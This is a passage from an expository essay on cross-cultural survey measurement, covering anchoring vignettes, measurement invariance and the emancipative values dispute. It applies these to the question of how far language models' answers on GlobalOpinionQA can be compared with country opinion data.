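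Researchers can ask people directly what democracy means to them, but they don't often do so. Abellán Artacho identified only seven surveys in Spain that had addressed the question. The recorded answers are usually short, and a coder puts each one into a category. In *Thin Descriptions* (2014), Schaffer drew on interviews in the Philippines to argue that such answers hide much of what people mean. For instance, two people may both say "freedom", but one may mean the right to criticise the president and the other being left alone by the police.

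The World Values Survey also asks how essential various features are to democracy, including free elections, taxing the rich to help the poor, and people obeying their rulers. In *Democracy Misunderstood* (2019), Helen Kirsch and Christian Welzel used these answers to adjust countries' support for democracy. They argued that in many countries, apparently strong support for democracy is really support for authoritarian rule.

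This adjustment treats the liberal idea of democracy as correct and other ideas as misunderstandings. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know how many people support free elections and civil rights, but less so for someone who wants a model to represent what people think in their own terms. The list also limits what respondents can express. For example, a Wolof speaker can't rate village consensus as essential because it isn't one of the listed features.

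Similar problems can arise within Europe. In *Vajon mire gondoltam?*, Messing, Ságvári and Simon (2014) examined the validity of the European Social Survey's questions about democracy. They call the survey one of Europe's most reliable comparative surveys but warn against analysing its data mechanically.

### Religion as identity, belief and practice

The Chinese General Social Survey asks "What is your religious belief?" and offers a list that includes Buddhism, Taoism, folk belief, Islam, Catholicism, Protestantism and no religious belief. In 2018, only 10 percent of adults chose a religion. Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023) compares this figure with answers to other questions. Pew is not allowed to run surveys in China, so it used data from this and other Chinese academic surveys.

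| What Chinese adults report | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying with a religion | 2018 | 10% |
| Religion is very or rather important in their lives | 2018 | 13% |
| Burning incense to deities at least a few times a year | 2016 | 26% |
| Believing in Buddha or a bodhisattva | 2018 | 33% |
| Believing in fengshui | 2018 | 47% |
| Caring whether special occasions fall on auspicious days | 2018 | 62% |
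| Visiting a family member's grave in the past year | 2018 | 75% |

Much of the difference comes from the word *zongjiao*, the usual translation of "religion". Chinese scholars adopted it in the early twentieth century while translating Western texts. It mainly refers to organised religions, of which the government recognises five. Many people regard offerings to ancestors or prayers to the god of wealth as *xisu* (custom). The government treats some other practices as *mixin* (superstition), but people disagree about where custom ends and superstition begins. Someone may therefore burn incense before a statue of Buddha and truthfully report having no *zongjiao*.

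The wording of the questions also affects the answers. The survey that found 33 percent believing in Buddha or a bodhisattva used the verb *xiangxin*, which can express a fairly weak belief. The identity question uses *xinyang*, which suggests a firm commitment, and only 4 percent named Buddhism as their religion. Political caution may lower the figures further, because the Communist Party regards religion as backward and the state restricts religious activity.

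A grave visit isn't necessarily religious either. Many people burn incense or paper money for their ancestors, while some Chinese Christians visit graves to honour their parents but avoid these rituals. The surveys have no question about whether people see spiritual meaning in such customs, so we can't add up the figures to get the true number of religious people.

Even a good list of religions would fit China poorly, because respondents have to choose one. About 40 percent of Chinese adults believe in at least one of Buddha or a bodhisattva, Taoist deities, ghosts, and other gods or religious figures, and half of them believe in more than one. About 7 percent believe in Jesus or in *Tianzhu*, the Catholic name for God, but only 2 percent do so while rejecting all other deities and supernatural forces.

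These choices greatly affect international comparisons. Pew Research Center reports that across 32 places with at least 20 million people, a median of 48 percent told the World Values Survey that religion is "very important" in their lives. Mainland China has the lowest share, at 3 percent. The share is also low in Japan (5 percent), South Korea (10 percent) and Taiwan (15 percent), where the usual words for religion have a similarly narrow meaning.

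Pew surveyed Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam for *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* (2024). The share of adults without a religion ranged from 27 percent in Taiwan to 61 percent in Hong Kong, but many of these people honoured their ancestors or believed in gods or spirits. Pew concluded that the region looks considerably more religious when surveys ask about belief and practice as well as identity.

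Pew has changed how it measures religion in China. Its older estimate combined identity, belief and practice, and classified 52 percent of the population as unaffiliated, according to China Christian Daily's *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (2025). In a 2025 report, Pew switched to *zongjiao* identity alone because it was the most comparable measure across countries and was more consistent over time. By that measure, about nine in ten Chinese adults have no religion.

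There is a good case for the change, because formal affiliation is a real fact about people and asking about it the same way each time makes trends easier to follow. But affiliation doesn't measure how religious people are more broadly, and a reader who sees China ranked as the least religious country by formal identity may easily miss the difference.

### What translators and test interviews can fix

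Survey organisations have procedures for catching such problems before a survey begins. The European Social Survey uses a team approach called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators work independently, then compare their versions with a reviewer's help. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements, and the team tests the questionnaire on a small sample and records the reasons for its decisions. This often works better than translating the text back into the original language and checking for differences, because a literal translation can pass that check and still mislead respondents.

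One World Values Survey item asks people to choose up to five qualities that are important to teach children. For "religious faith", the Chinese questionnaire used a phrase meaning "devout religious belief". Only 1 percent of Chinese respondents chose it, compared with a median of 35 percent across the 32 places. A good translator could bring the question closer to the English by removing "devout". That might not change the result much, though, because the phrase would still contain *zongjiao*, and Chinese has no single word that covers everything "religion" can mean in English.

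Cognitive interviews help researchers learn how people understand a question. An interviewer asks a few people to think aloud as they answer, or follows up with questions such as "Who came to mind when you heard 'most people'?" If several Chinese participants said they left out temple visits because they considered them customs, the researchers would know that the religion question missed those visits and could add a question about them.

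These interviews can reveal a problem but not how common it is, since they usually involve only a few dozen people. They also cannot supply a word that a language lacks. Researchers therefore combine them with statistical tests of whether answers are comparable, and some build questionnaires from local categories.

### Anchoring vignettes

People sometimes understand a question the same way but use its answer scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than those in any other Indian state, but they also report the most illness. People in Bihar, where medical care is poor and lives are short, report the least. From these reports alone, Bihar would seem to have the healthiest population.

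King and colleagues correct for differences in how respondents use a rating scale by adding anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves, then rate the people in the vignettes on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the vignette ratings show how differently respondents use the scale.

One set of vignettes concerns how much say people have in getting the government to address the issues that interest them. All the characters lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and looks certain to win. Moses can't vote, thinks that nobody in the government cares, and "suffers in silence". Answers run from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). Suppose two people respond as follows.

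| | Own say | Moses's say | Alison's say | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 3 | 5 | Equal to Moses |
| Second person | 2 | 1 | 4 | Between Moses and Alison |

The first person reports having more say than the second, but claims only as much as Moses, who has almost none. The second claims more than Moses, so the correction reverses their order. Two vignettes give five corrected categories, because a person can be below Moses, equal to him, between him and Alison, equal to her, or above her. In general, $J$ vignettes give $2J+1$ categories if respondents put the vignettes in the same order.

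If we treat the answers as evenly spaced numbers, we can also calculate a corrected score,

$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1},$$

where $y$ is the person's own rating, $z_1$ is the rating for Moses and $z_2$ is the rating for Alison. Moses's position becomes 0 and Alison's becomes 1. The first person gets $(3-3)/(5-3) = 0$, and the second gets $(2-1)/(4-1) \approx 0.33$.

King and colleagues used five such vignettes with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed their long-ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, but the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents did. The correction reversed this result, and 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

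The samples were pretests, so the result strictly applies only to the people surveyed. It also couldn't be checked against a direct measure of political influence. For eyesight, the method's developers could compare people's own ratings with an eye chart. The chart showed that Slovak respondents saw better than Chinese respondents, but their own ratings gave the opposite order. Correcting the ratings with vignettes put the two countries in the same order as the eye chart.

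Vignettes work only if people judge themselves by the same standard as the characters. Someone who feels inferior to the characters may require more influence for themselves than for a character before choosing "a lot of say." Respondents also have to understand the vignettes in the same way. If some people think of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections, the correction fails. Later work, such as *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, helps researchers evaluate and choose vignettes, but the vignettes must still describe something that all respondents can place on one scale.

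King and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure, including theirs, can produce comparable measures if a variable means something completely different in each region.

Vignettes can't correct every difference in how people rate democracy. Researchers could describe two imaginary countries, one with free elections but widespread poverty, and another without elections but with leaders who take good care of people. If Chinese and American respondents both rated the first country as more democratic, but the Chinese gave both countries higher marks, vignettes could correct the difference. If most Chinese respondents instead rated the second country as more democratic, vignettes couldn't correct that, because stretching or shifting the scale can't reverse the order of two countries on it. The vignettes would still show that the two groups meant different things by democracy.

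Vignettes would help even less with the standard trust question, which has only two answers and leaves people to decide whom it is about. They also can't create a missing category. A vignette about a woman who burns incense for her ancestors might show that Chinese respondents don't call her religious, but researchers couldn't use it to determine whether she should be counted as religious.

### What happens to the target

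At least one GlobalOpinionQA question uses the word "democracy". It asks respondents to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, and Durmus and colleagues put it to their model. Some of the Russians who chose the economy may associate democracy with the economic collapse of the 1990s. If so, their answers partly express a judgment about that decade.

GlobalOpinionQA probably also includes the trust question, the democracy rating and the question about the importance of religion. Anthropic's dataset card doesn't list the questions, but all three appear in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The dataset has 353 items from that wave, more than the 290 questions in the survey's core questionnaire.

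If vignettes can repair an item, its target distribution has to change from the shares of respondents who chose "some say" or "a lot of say" to the shares who placed themselves below Moses, equal to him and so on. Researchers would also have to ask the model to rate Moses and Alison, so that its own answer is on the same scale as the target. They can't make this correction from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains only the original answer shares. They would need a survey that included suitable vignettes, although King and colleagues' statistical version of the method requires only some respondents to rate them.

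Splitting the trust question would replace one target with six, so trust would count six times as much in the similarity score unless researchers averaged the six first. The new targets would show how many people trust strangers, but not what people mean when they say that most people can be trusted.

To see why, suppose that in each of two countries, half the people trust their neighbours, half trust strangers, and half say most people can be trusted. In the first country, the people who trust strangers say this, while in the second, the people who trust their neighbours do. Both countries have the same marginal distributions, meaning the shares of people giving each answer to each question, but "most people" covers a much wider circle in the first. A model could match every share in both countries without reflecting this difference. To estimate the radius, Delhey, Newton and Welzel needed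 to know how each person answered several questions, which GlobalOpinionQA doesn't record.

No single survey question can measure how religious people in China are, so the target depends on which question researchers choose. Suppose a model answers yes to a question about being religious in 10 percent of its runs. If the target is the share of Chinese adults who identify with a religion, the model matches it perfectly. On the GlobalOpinionQA measure, its similarity would fall to 0.76 if the target were the share who believe in Buddha or a bodhisattva, and to 0.41 if it were the share who visited a family grave. Researchers could avoid choosing by using all three questions, as long as each target kept its own label. A model trained only on the identity question might learn to assume that a Chinese user who asks about offerings for a dead grandmother sees no religious meaning in them.

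## Statistical tests of whether answers can be compared

Vignettes and test interviews require new data, but researchers can also look for problems in existing answers by checking whether answers that correlate in one country also correlate in another. They are testing for measurement invariance, which holds when a set of questions measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group.

### The factor model

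The tests assume that people's answers to related questions depend on something researchers can't observe directly, called a latent trait. For example, the World Values Survey asks how acceptable people find divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and a general acceptance of personal choice might explain all three answers. For person $i$ in country $g$, the model of the answer to item $j$ is

$$x_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}.$$

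Here $\eta_{ig}$ is the person's level of the trait. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, the intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ is whatever else affected the answer. The loading and the intercept have the country subscript $g$, so people with the same level of the trait may answer differently in different countries. In the formula for distributional pluralism, the question and the answers have no such subscript.

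*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which introduces political scientists to the tests, describes three levels of invariance. Each level adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on the trait | No scores yet, but the items measure the same trait |
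| Metric | The loadings as well | How much the trait varies, and how it relates to other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Countries' average levels of the trait |

Researchers first fit the model to all the countries without these restrictions, then require equal loadings, and finally equal intercepts as well. They reject a restriction if it makes the model fit much worse. Under a common rule, they reject equal loadings if the comparative fit index, on which 1 is the best score, falls by more than 0.01 and other measures of fit also get worse. When there are many countries, some researchers allow a fall of 0.02.

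To see why intercepts matter, suppose that people in two countries are equally accepting of personal choice, with an average trait of 5, and that every loading is 1. In the first country, every intercept is 0. In the second, the translator's word for "divorce" also covers a friendly separation, which adds 1.5 points to everyone's answer on that item. The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, are as follows.

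| | Divorce | Abortion | Homosexuality | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second country | 6.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The second country seems half a point more accepting, although its people have the same attitudes. The items pass the metric test because their loadings are equal, but they fail the scalar test because the divorce item's intercept differs between the countries. Researchers could then let that intercept vary and compare the countries using the other two items. This is called partial invariance, and a common rule of thumb requires at least half the items to work the same way in every country.

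The test catches this error only because it affects one item. If people in the second country added 1.5 points to all three answers, perhaps out of politeness, the averages would be 6.5 on every item. The same averages would result if they really were 1.5 points more accepting, since

$$(\tau_j + 1.5) + \eta = \tau_j + (\eta + 1.5).$$

No test based on these answers can tell the two cases apart. The items would pass at all three levels, and the false difference would be three times as large as before. Vignettes could reveal the problem.

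### An index of values that fails

The most prominent dispute about these tests concerns the index of emancipative values, which combines twelve World Values Survey items into a score for how much people want freedom from domination, for themselves and others. The index has four parts: autonomy (whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience), choice (acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality between men and women, and voice (free speech and having a say in decisions). Christian Welzel designed the index, building on the work of the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. European Values Study's *Measurement Equivalence?* lists Welzel as vice-president of the World Values Survey Association.

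In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this index and several related ones on surveys from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that most of the measures were comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. But Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that they used a simplified version of the index. They also tested it in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and in three of those they included only one country.

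Sokolov tested all twelve items in all ten zones, using the survey's sixth wave. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was very weak, negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. A negative loading means that people with more of the supposed trait give answers that indicate less of it. The index therefore failed even the configural test. Rudnev had earlier tried a similar analysis with a colleague, but the software couldn't find a solution, which he blamed on the differences between countries (*Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, 2016).

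The three choice items in the index did much better. Sokolov tested them with an approximate method that lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries, and they passed across all the countries in the survey. He suggests that people understand these questions in similar ways because nearly every society has long had strict norms about sex and reproduction, whereas political liberty and permissive parenting are more abstract and Western ideas. However, the method was new, and Sokolov warns that its rules were still uncertain. Later simulations suggest that to rank countries accurately, researchers may need to allow much smaller differences in loadings and intercepts than early guidance did.

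### Judging an index by what it predicts

Welzel and Inglehart don't think these failures matter much. *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2015) proposes judging an index mainly by its links to other facts about societies, not by how well its items go together. According to Sokolov's account of their reply to Alemán and Woods, their value indices explain 60 to 80 percent of the differences between some 100 countries on dozens of measures of development, cultural heritage and institutions. An index that measured nothing real could hardly do this. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that tests of internal coherence lead scholars to discard measures with strong external links.

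They also argue that the index describes societies, not individual personalities. One person's answers contain a lot of random error, but the errors largely cancel out in an average over a thousand people. Items that are weakly related among individuals can therefore be strongly related among country averages.

Welzel and Inglehart also argue that the factor model doesn't suit their index. The model assumes that a trait causes the answers, so the answers should go together. Methodologists call this a reflective measure. Welzel and Inglehart say their index is formative, meaning that the items define it, as the prices of particular goods define a consumer price index. On this view, the answers don't have to go together, just as rent can rise while bread gets cheaper without making a price index invalid.

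Sokolov replies that averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. He writes the answer as

$$y_{ijg} = \eta_{ijg} + u_{jg} + \varepsilon_{ijg},$$

where $\eta_{ijg}$ is now the person's true attitude on item $j$, $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ is individual error and $u_{jg}$ is an error shared by everyone in the country, such as the effect of a poor translation. With a large enough sample, $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ averages out, but $u_{jg}$ stays the same however many people answer. If one translation problem or local habit of answering affects several items, it can also make their country averages seem more closely related than they are.

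Sokolov estimated the effect of measurement error for choice, the only part of the index where the model allowed it. Correcting for the error weakened the cross-country correlation between average acceptance of choice and willingness to fight for one's country by about a tenth, from −0.499 to −0.443. The error may be larger for the other parts of the index, but they fail the tests so badly that he couldn't use the same model to correct them.

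He also found that an index can predict well because of only a few of its parts. The whole index correlated at 0.83 with a measure of effective democracy, and choice alone correlated at 0.81. Voice and autonomy each correlated below 0.6, and voice added nothing significant once he accounted for either choice or equality. The strong overall correlation therefore gives little reason to think that all twelve items measure what they should.

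Sokolov responds to the formative defence by asking what researchers would do if the next survey left out one part of the index. He thinks they would expect to estimate the missing part from the others, which makes sense only if all the parts reflect a common trait. Rent and the price of bread, for example, don't reflect a common trait, so you couldn't work out one from the other.

### Whether closed scales cause the failures

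In 2021, Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues proposed a non-cultural explanation for the failed tests. *Against the Mainstream* (2023), a later defence, restates their argument that non-invariance is an arithmetical consequence of comparing groups with very different averages on scales that have a fixed top and bottom.

Suppose a survey asks two yes-or-no questions, one about whether divorce is acceptable and one about whether abortion is. In one country, half the people accept divorce and the same half accept abortion, so the correlation between the answers is 1. In another country, 10 percent accept divorce and 2 percent accept abortion, and everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The answers are as closely related as those percentages allow, but their correlation is only 0.43. Loadings depend on correlations, so they could differ greatly between the two countries even if everyone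 understood both questions in the same way.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that some forms of factor analysis are designed for such answers. These treat a "yes" as a sign that a continuous attitude has passed some threshold, and they estimate the correlation between the attitudes instead of the answers. In the example, the estimate could be close to 1 in both countries. Sokolov had already used a method of this type, because nine of the twelve items have only a few ordered answers. The arithmetic of closed scales is therefore a weaker explanation for his results than for those of a simpler analysis. It may still explain some of them, since even these methods become unreliable when very few people choose an answer, such as 30 people (2 percent) in a sample of 1,500.

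Meuleman and colleagues also object to replacing invariance tests with external correlations. A correlation between countries' average scores and their level of democracy is meaningful only if the averages are comparable, which is the point in dispute.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make a related argument in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. If relatives in poorer countries listened in on interviews more often, and people then gave stricter answers about homosexuality than they would in private, the index would correlate with national wealth, as Welzel's theory predicts, even if private attitudes were the same everywhere. As evidence, Fischer and colleagues report systematic bias in earlier research on intelligence and response styles, in two simulations and in data on the choice items, so even the part of the index that passed Sokolov's tests may be biased.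 But they agree with Welzel that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions.

*Against the Mainstream* replies to both groups of critics that failed tests are inconclusive when countries' averages differ widely. That seems right, though the claim is limited. The critics have shown that the twelve items correlate differently in different parts of the world, but not that people understand the questions differently. Sokolov himself quotes a methodologist who says that a test can fail even when people understand the questions in the same way.

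Welzel and his colleagues have also shown that the index follows real differences between societies, but this doesn't establish that it correctly measures the size of the gap between any two countries. A researcher studying whether value change usually precedes democracy may be able to accept that uncertainty. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a model to match a country's answers, because the target is a set of exact percentages.

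Whether an index passes can depend on the approach. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* examined two indices that Kirsch and Welzel had built from people's answers about what is essential to democracy. The standard tests didn't support comparing country averages on the liberal index, but it came close enough to invariance for alignment, a newer statistical method, to give reasonably precise averages. The authoritarian index failed even the configural test. The paper still defends it as a formative measure, on the grounds that it is related to other variables in the expected ways.

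### Single items cannot be tested

Both sides in this dispute are discussing indices with several items. GlobalOpinionQA compares one item at a time, and for a single item the average answer in a country is

$$\bar{x}_g = \tau_g + \lambda_g \bar{\eta}_g.$$

If the average answer to a single question is 5 in one country and 6.5 in another, the second country may have a higher average level of the trait, a higher intercept or a different loading. Nothing else in the data distinguishes these possibilities. Sokolov quotes the political scientist Daniel Stegmueller, who says that with a single item "cross-national equivalence cannot be tested but must be assumed".

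GlobalOpinionQA's items can't be tested in groups either, because the dataset contains only marginal distributions, and fitting a factor model requires each respondent's answers to several questions. Researchers could use the original surveys, which have this information, to test whichever items belong together. That would work for the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, but many of Pew's questions about particular leaders or events have no obvious related questions to group them with.

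Even a set of items that passed at the scalar level might not be suitable for the similarity score. Scalar invariance allows researchers to compare average levels of a trait, but the score depends on the share of people who chose each option, which is also affected by how people use the scale. In an example adapted from Sokolov, everyone in two countries agrees equally with a statement. In the first country, where people like emphatic answers, 80 percent choose "strongly agree" and 20 percent "agree". In the second, the shares are reversed. The similarity between these countries on the GlobalOpinionQA measure is only 0.47. Sokolov acknowledges that real differences in response style are often much smaller.

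Even when a model only has to match one country, researchers are still comparing two groups of respondents. If the target is Chile's answers, it doesn't matter whether Egyptians understood the question in the same way, but researchers have to assume that the item works the same way for Chileans and the model.

### When a model agrees with opposite statements

Many personality questionnaires contain pairs of items with opposite meanings, which provide a simple check on this assumption. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should usually disagree with "I keep my cool". If they agree with both, they may be choosing the same side of the scale regardless of what the items say.

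*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) found that average answers to forward- and reverse-worded items had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 among people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 among models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites these figures. It did not measure them itself, since its questions ask for a choice between two courses of action and have no reversed versions. Its summary of the earlier study mentions 29 questionnaires and tasks, but these correlations come from only five scales in one 300-item personality questionnaire.

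Meyer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 56 models and used the answers of 20,993 people for comparison. They assume that each respondent has a trait $\theta$ and a response bias $b$, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about. If $m$ is the middle of the scale, the expected averages are

$$\bar{R}_{\text{forward}} = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{reverse}} = (2m - \theta) + b.$$

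The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. The trait is therefore the midpoint plus half their difference, and the bias is half their sum minus the midpoint. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item about worrying and every item about staying calm. Its estimated trait is $3 + (4-4)/2 = 3$, which is neutral, and its bias is $(4+4)/2 - 3 = 1$. If the survey had only the items about worrying, the model would look anxious.

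Under this statistical model, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages. For anxiety and related feelings, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among AI models, so bias explains about 9 percent of the differences between people and 84 percent of those between AI models. Across all five traits, bias explains 9 to 16 percent of the differences for people and 81 to 90 percent for AI models.

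Bias can also make a questionnaire seem reliable. Across the 29 questionnaires and tasks, models' answers were highly consistent when nearly all the items ran in the same direction, but their consistency fell to about zero when half the items were reversed. People's answers became only modestly less consistent. An index of values whose items all run in one direction could therefore give a model a stable, coherent profile that mostly reflects how it uses the scale.

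These results probably exaggerate the problem for the best models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and five of these gave the same answer to every item. The ten commercial models had about half the bias of the open ones on average, but still more than people. The figures of 81 to 90 percent describe differences between models, not how much bias determines any one model's answers. Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and attitudes to risk, and they say other subjects remain untested. Questions about abortion or democracy might produce more or less bias.

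Models can be either more or less consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) includes one dataset in which people who saw the same personality item twice gave the same answer about 73 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a Qwen model and 99 percent for a Gemma model. Another model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93 percent of the time but contradicted itself on about 21 percent of opposing items. When the researchers asked how strongly people would believe something if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of scientists agreed on it, nearly half of the people lowered their belief at some point as agreement rose, but none of the models did. A model meant to stand in for people should make such mistakes about as often as they do.

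A full invariance test is hard to run on AI models because the factor model requires respondents who differ from one another. If researchers ask a single model the same questions a thousand times, the variation comes from random sampling, not from differences in people's traits. Researchers can treat different models as the respondents, as Meyer and colleagues did, or have one model play many characters, but neither group clearly corresponds to a country's population. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, some models' answers varied too little for the planned comparisons, and the paper does not claim to have established invariance for the rest.

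Human answers aren't a perfect standard either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, checked 12 pairs of psychological scales that should measure different things. In the human sample, the scales in four of the pairs were too closely related to count as distinct.

### Changing only the format of a question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the presentation of GlobalOpinionQA questions affects models' answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that had four ordered options and complete data for 15 countries. They varied the presentation in two ways that don't change a question's meaning, reversing the order of the options and switching between asking for an option's number and asking for its text.

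The researchers placed the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the effects of changing the format with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of the distance from one option to the next. Changes in format often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114. Two researchers using different formats might therefore conclude that the same model resembled different countries.

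Khan and colleagues also tested steering by asking the models to answer as people from each country and measuring how far their answers were from the human ones. With one published prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers, it was 1.94 times. By this measure, people from another country were, on average, a better guide to a country's opinions than a model prompted to represent it.

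Some of this gap may come from the method of comparison. Each country's position on a question is probably an average of its people's answers, which tends to lie near the middle of the scale. The models answered at temperature 0 and had to pick one option. A typical citizen who had to pick one option would also be further from the country averages than those averages are from each other. This problem affects the comparison with the format changes less, because that comparison uses a model's average over all the questions.

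In a further experiment, the researchers checked whether a respondent's position on some cultural dimensions, such as individualism, is enough to predict the others. Groupings of countries based on only one or two dimensions were little better than chance, both in human data and in the models' answers. This result is a reason to distrust broad claims from narrow surveys, not evidence of a defect specific to models. Khan and colleagues add that their results don't invalidate all such evaluations, and that stability may hold in particular cases.

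In *GYROval*, Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 224 scenarios about cultural values. They also tested 11 of these models with a Russian translation and at a second temperature setting. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even though individual scores could shift by more than 20 percent of the scale. A stable ranking helps in deciding which of two models is more secular, but it is of little use for distributional pluralism, which depends on the scores themselves. The study also had no human respondents for comparison.

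### What counts as signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, combined two sources of instability in one measure. They put ten World Values Survey questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. They repeated each question with ten random seeds (the starting values for the random draws) and also asked it with 30 different instructions, which varied in wording and in tone from neutral to friendly or combative. For a model $m$ and a question $q$, they calculated

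$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

The numerator of the noise-to-signal ratio is the standard deviation of the answers across seeds plus their standard deviation across instructions. A ratio above 1 means there is more noise than signal. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had enough answers (42 percent), and the highest was 5.56.

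$\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question, not a measure of differences between human cultures. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.3 across seeds and 0.4 across instructions. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratio is 1.17 and the model fails. If replacing a few of the other models with ones whose answers are more unusual raises the standard deviation to 2, the ratio drops to 0.35, although the model's answers haven't changed.

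The 49 failures therefore show that a single answer often can't distinguish one of these models from the others. They don't show how the noise compares with the difference between countries such as Egypt and Chile, which is closer to what Khan and colleagues measured. The figure also depends on adding the two standard deviations, which Nguyen and Ahmad describe as a cautious upper bound. If the sources of noise are independent, the usual formula gives $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ instead of 0.7. The ratio in the first example would be 0.83, and the model would pass.

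When Nguyen and Ahmad placed the models on a map of countries' values, changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but barely moved another. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 reworded prompts. Even so, that question had one of the lowest typical noise ratios, partly because several other models answered with the highest possible score every time.

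Llama 3.1 8B refused every question on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused to answer on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left out these model-question pairs, since counting a refusal as an unchanging answer would have made the model look perfectly reliable on that question. When they reworded a question to avoid refusals, asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, its typical noise ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

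They call the ratio a check on reliability, not validity. A model's answers can be stable and still be no evidence of anyone's culture. Qwen2.5-3B was among the most stable models in the study and came out as the most secular of the ten they could place on the map, but a consistent habit of choosing certain numbers could produce the same result.

### Categories that no item contains

These tests use only the answers to questions that somebody chose to ask. If three items about protecting the environment had the same loadings and intercepts among Andean villagers and conservationists in Lima, the items would pass at every level. A villager who feared a mountain's anger could still get the same score as a conservationist who wanted to save a frog, because the factor model contains only the answers to those items and a trait inferred from them.

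A failed test can be more helpful than a passed one, because it may identify an item that works differently in one group. Interviewers can then ask people why. This only works if the missing category affects some items more than others. If it affects all items equally, or affects people's reasons but not their choices, the answers contain no sign of it.

An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that omitting one answer option can greatly change a model's apparent preferences. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.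 A more careful analysis of the forced choices could not have shown this, because they didn't include a neutral answer.

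## What is lost when plurality is measured as spread of answers

A survey item reduces many people's outlooks to a few percentages, and the GlobalOpinionQA score compares only those percentages. We can use some notation to state what this comparison assumes and find which differences between people could remain even with a perfect score.

### One rule from positions to options

Let a person's position, written $\theta$, be everything in their outlook that bears on a question: what they want, why they want it and how they understand the matter. A survey item is then a rule that takes positions to options. Since people with the same position sometimes answer differently, the rule consists of probabilities. Let $K_g(o \mid \theta)$ be the chance that a member of group $g$ with position $\theta$ chooses option $o$, and let $\pi_g(\theta)$ be the share of the group with that position. The share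 that chooses the option is

$$P_g(o) = \sum_\theta K_g(o \mid \theta)\,\pi_g(\theta).$$

Surveys measure only $P_g$. When researchers treat a difference between the answers of groups $A$ and $B$ as a difference in their positions, they assume that

$$K_A(o \mid \theta) = K_B(o \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } o \text{ and } \theta.$$

The assumption is that two people with the same position are equally likely to choose any given option, whichever group they belong to. Measurement invariance is a version of this assumption in which a position is a point on a scale.

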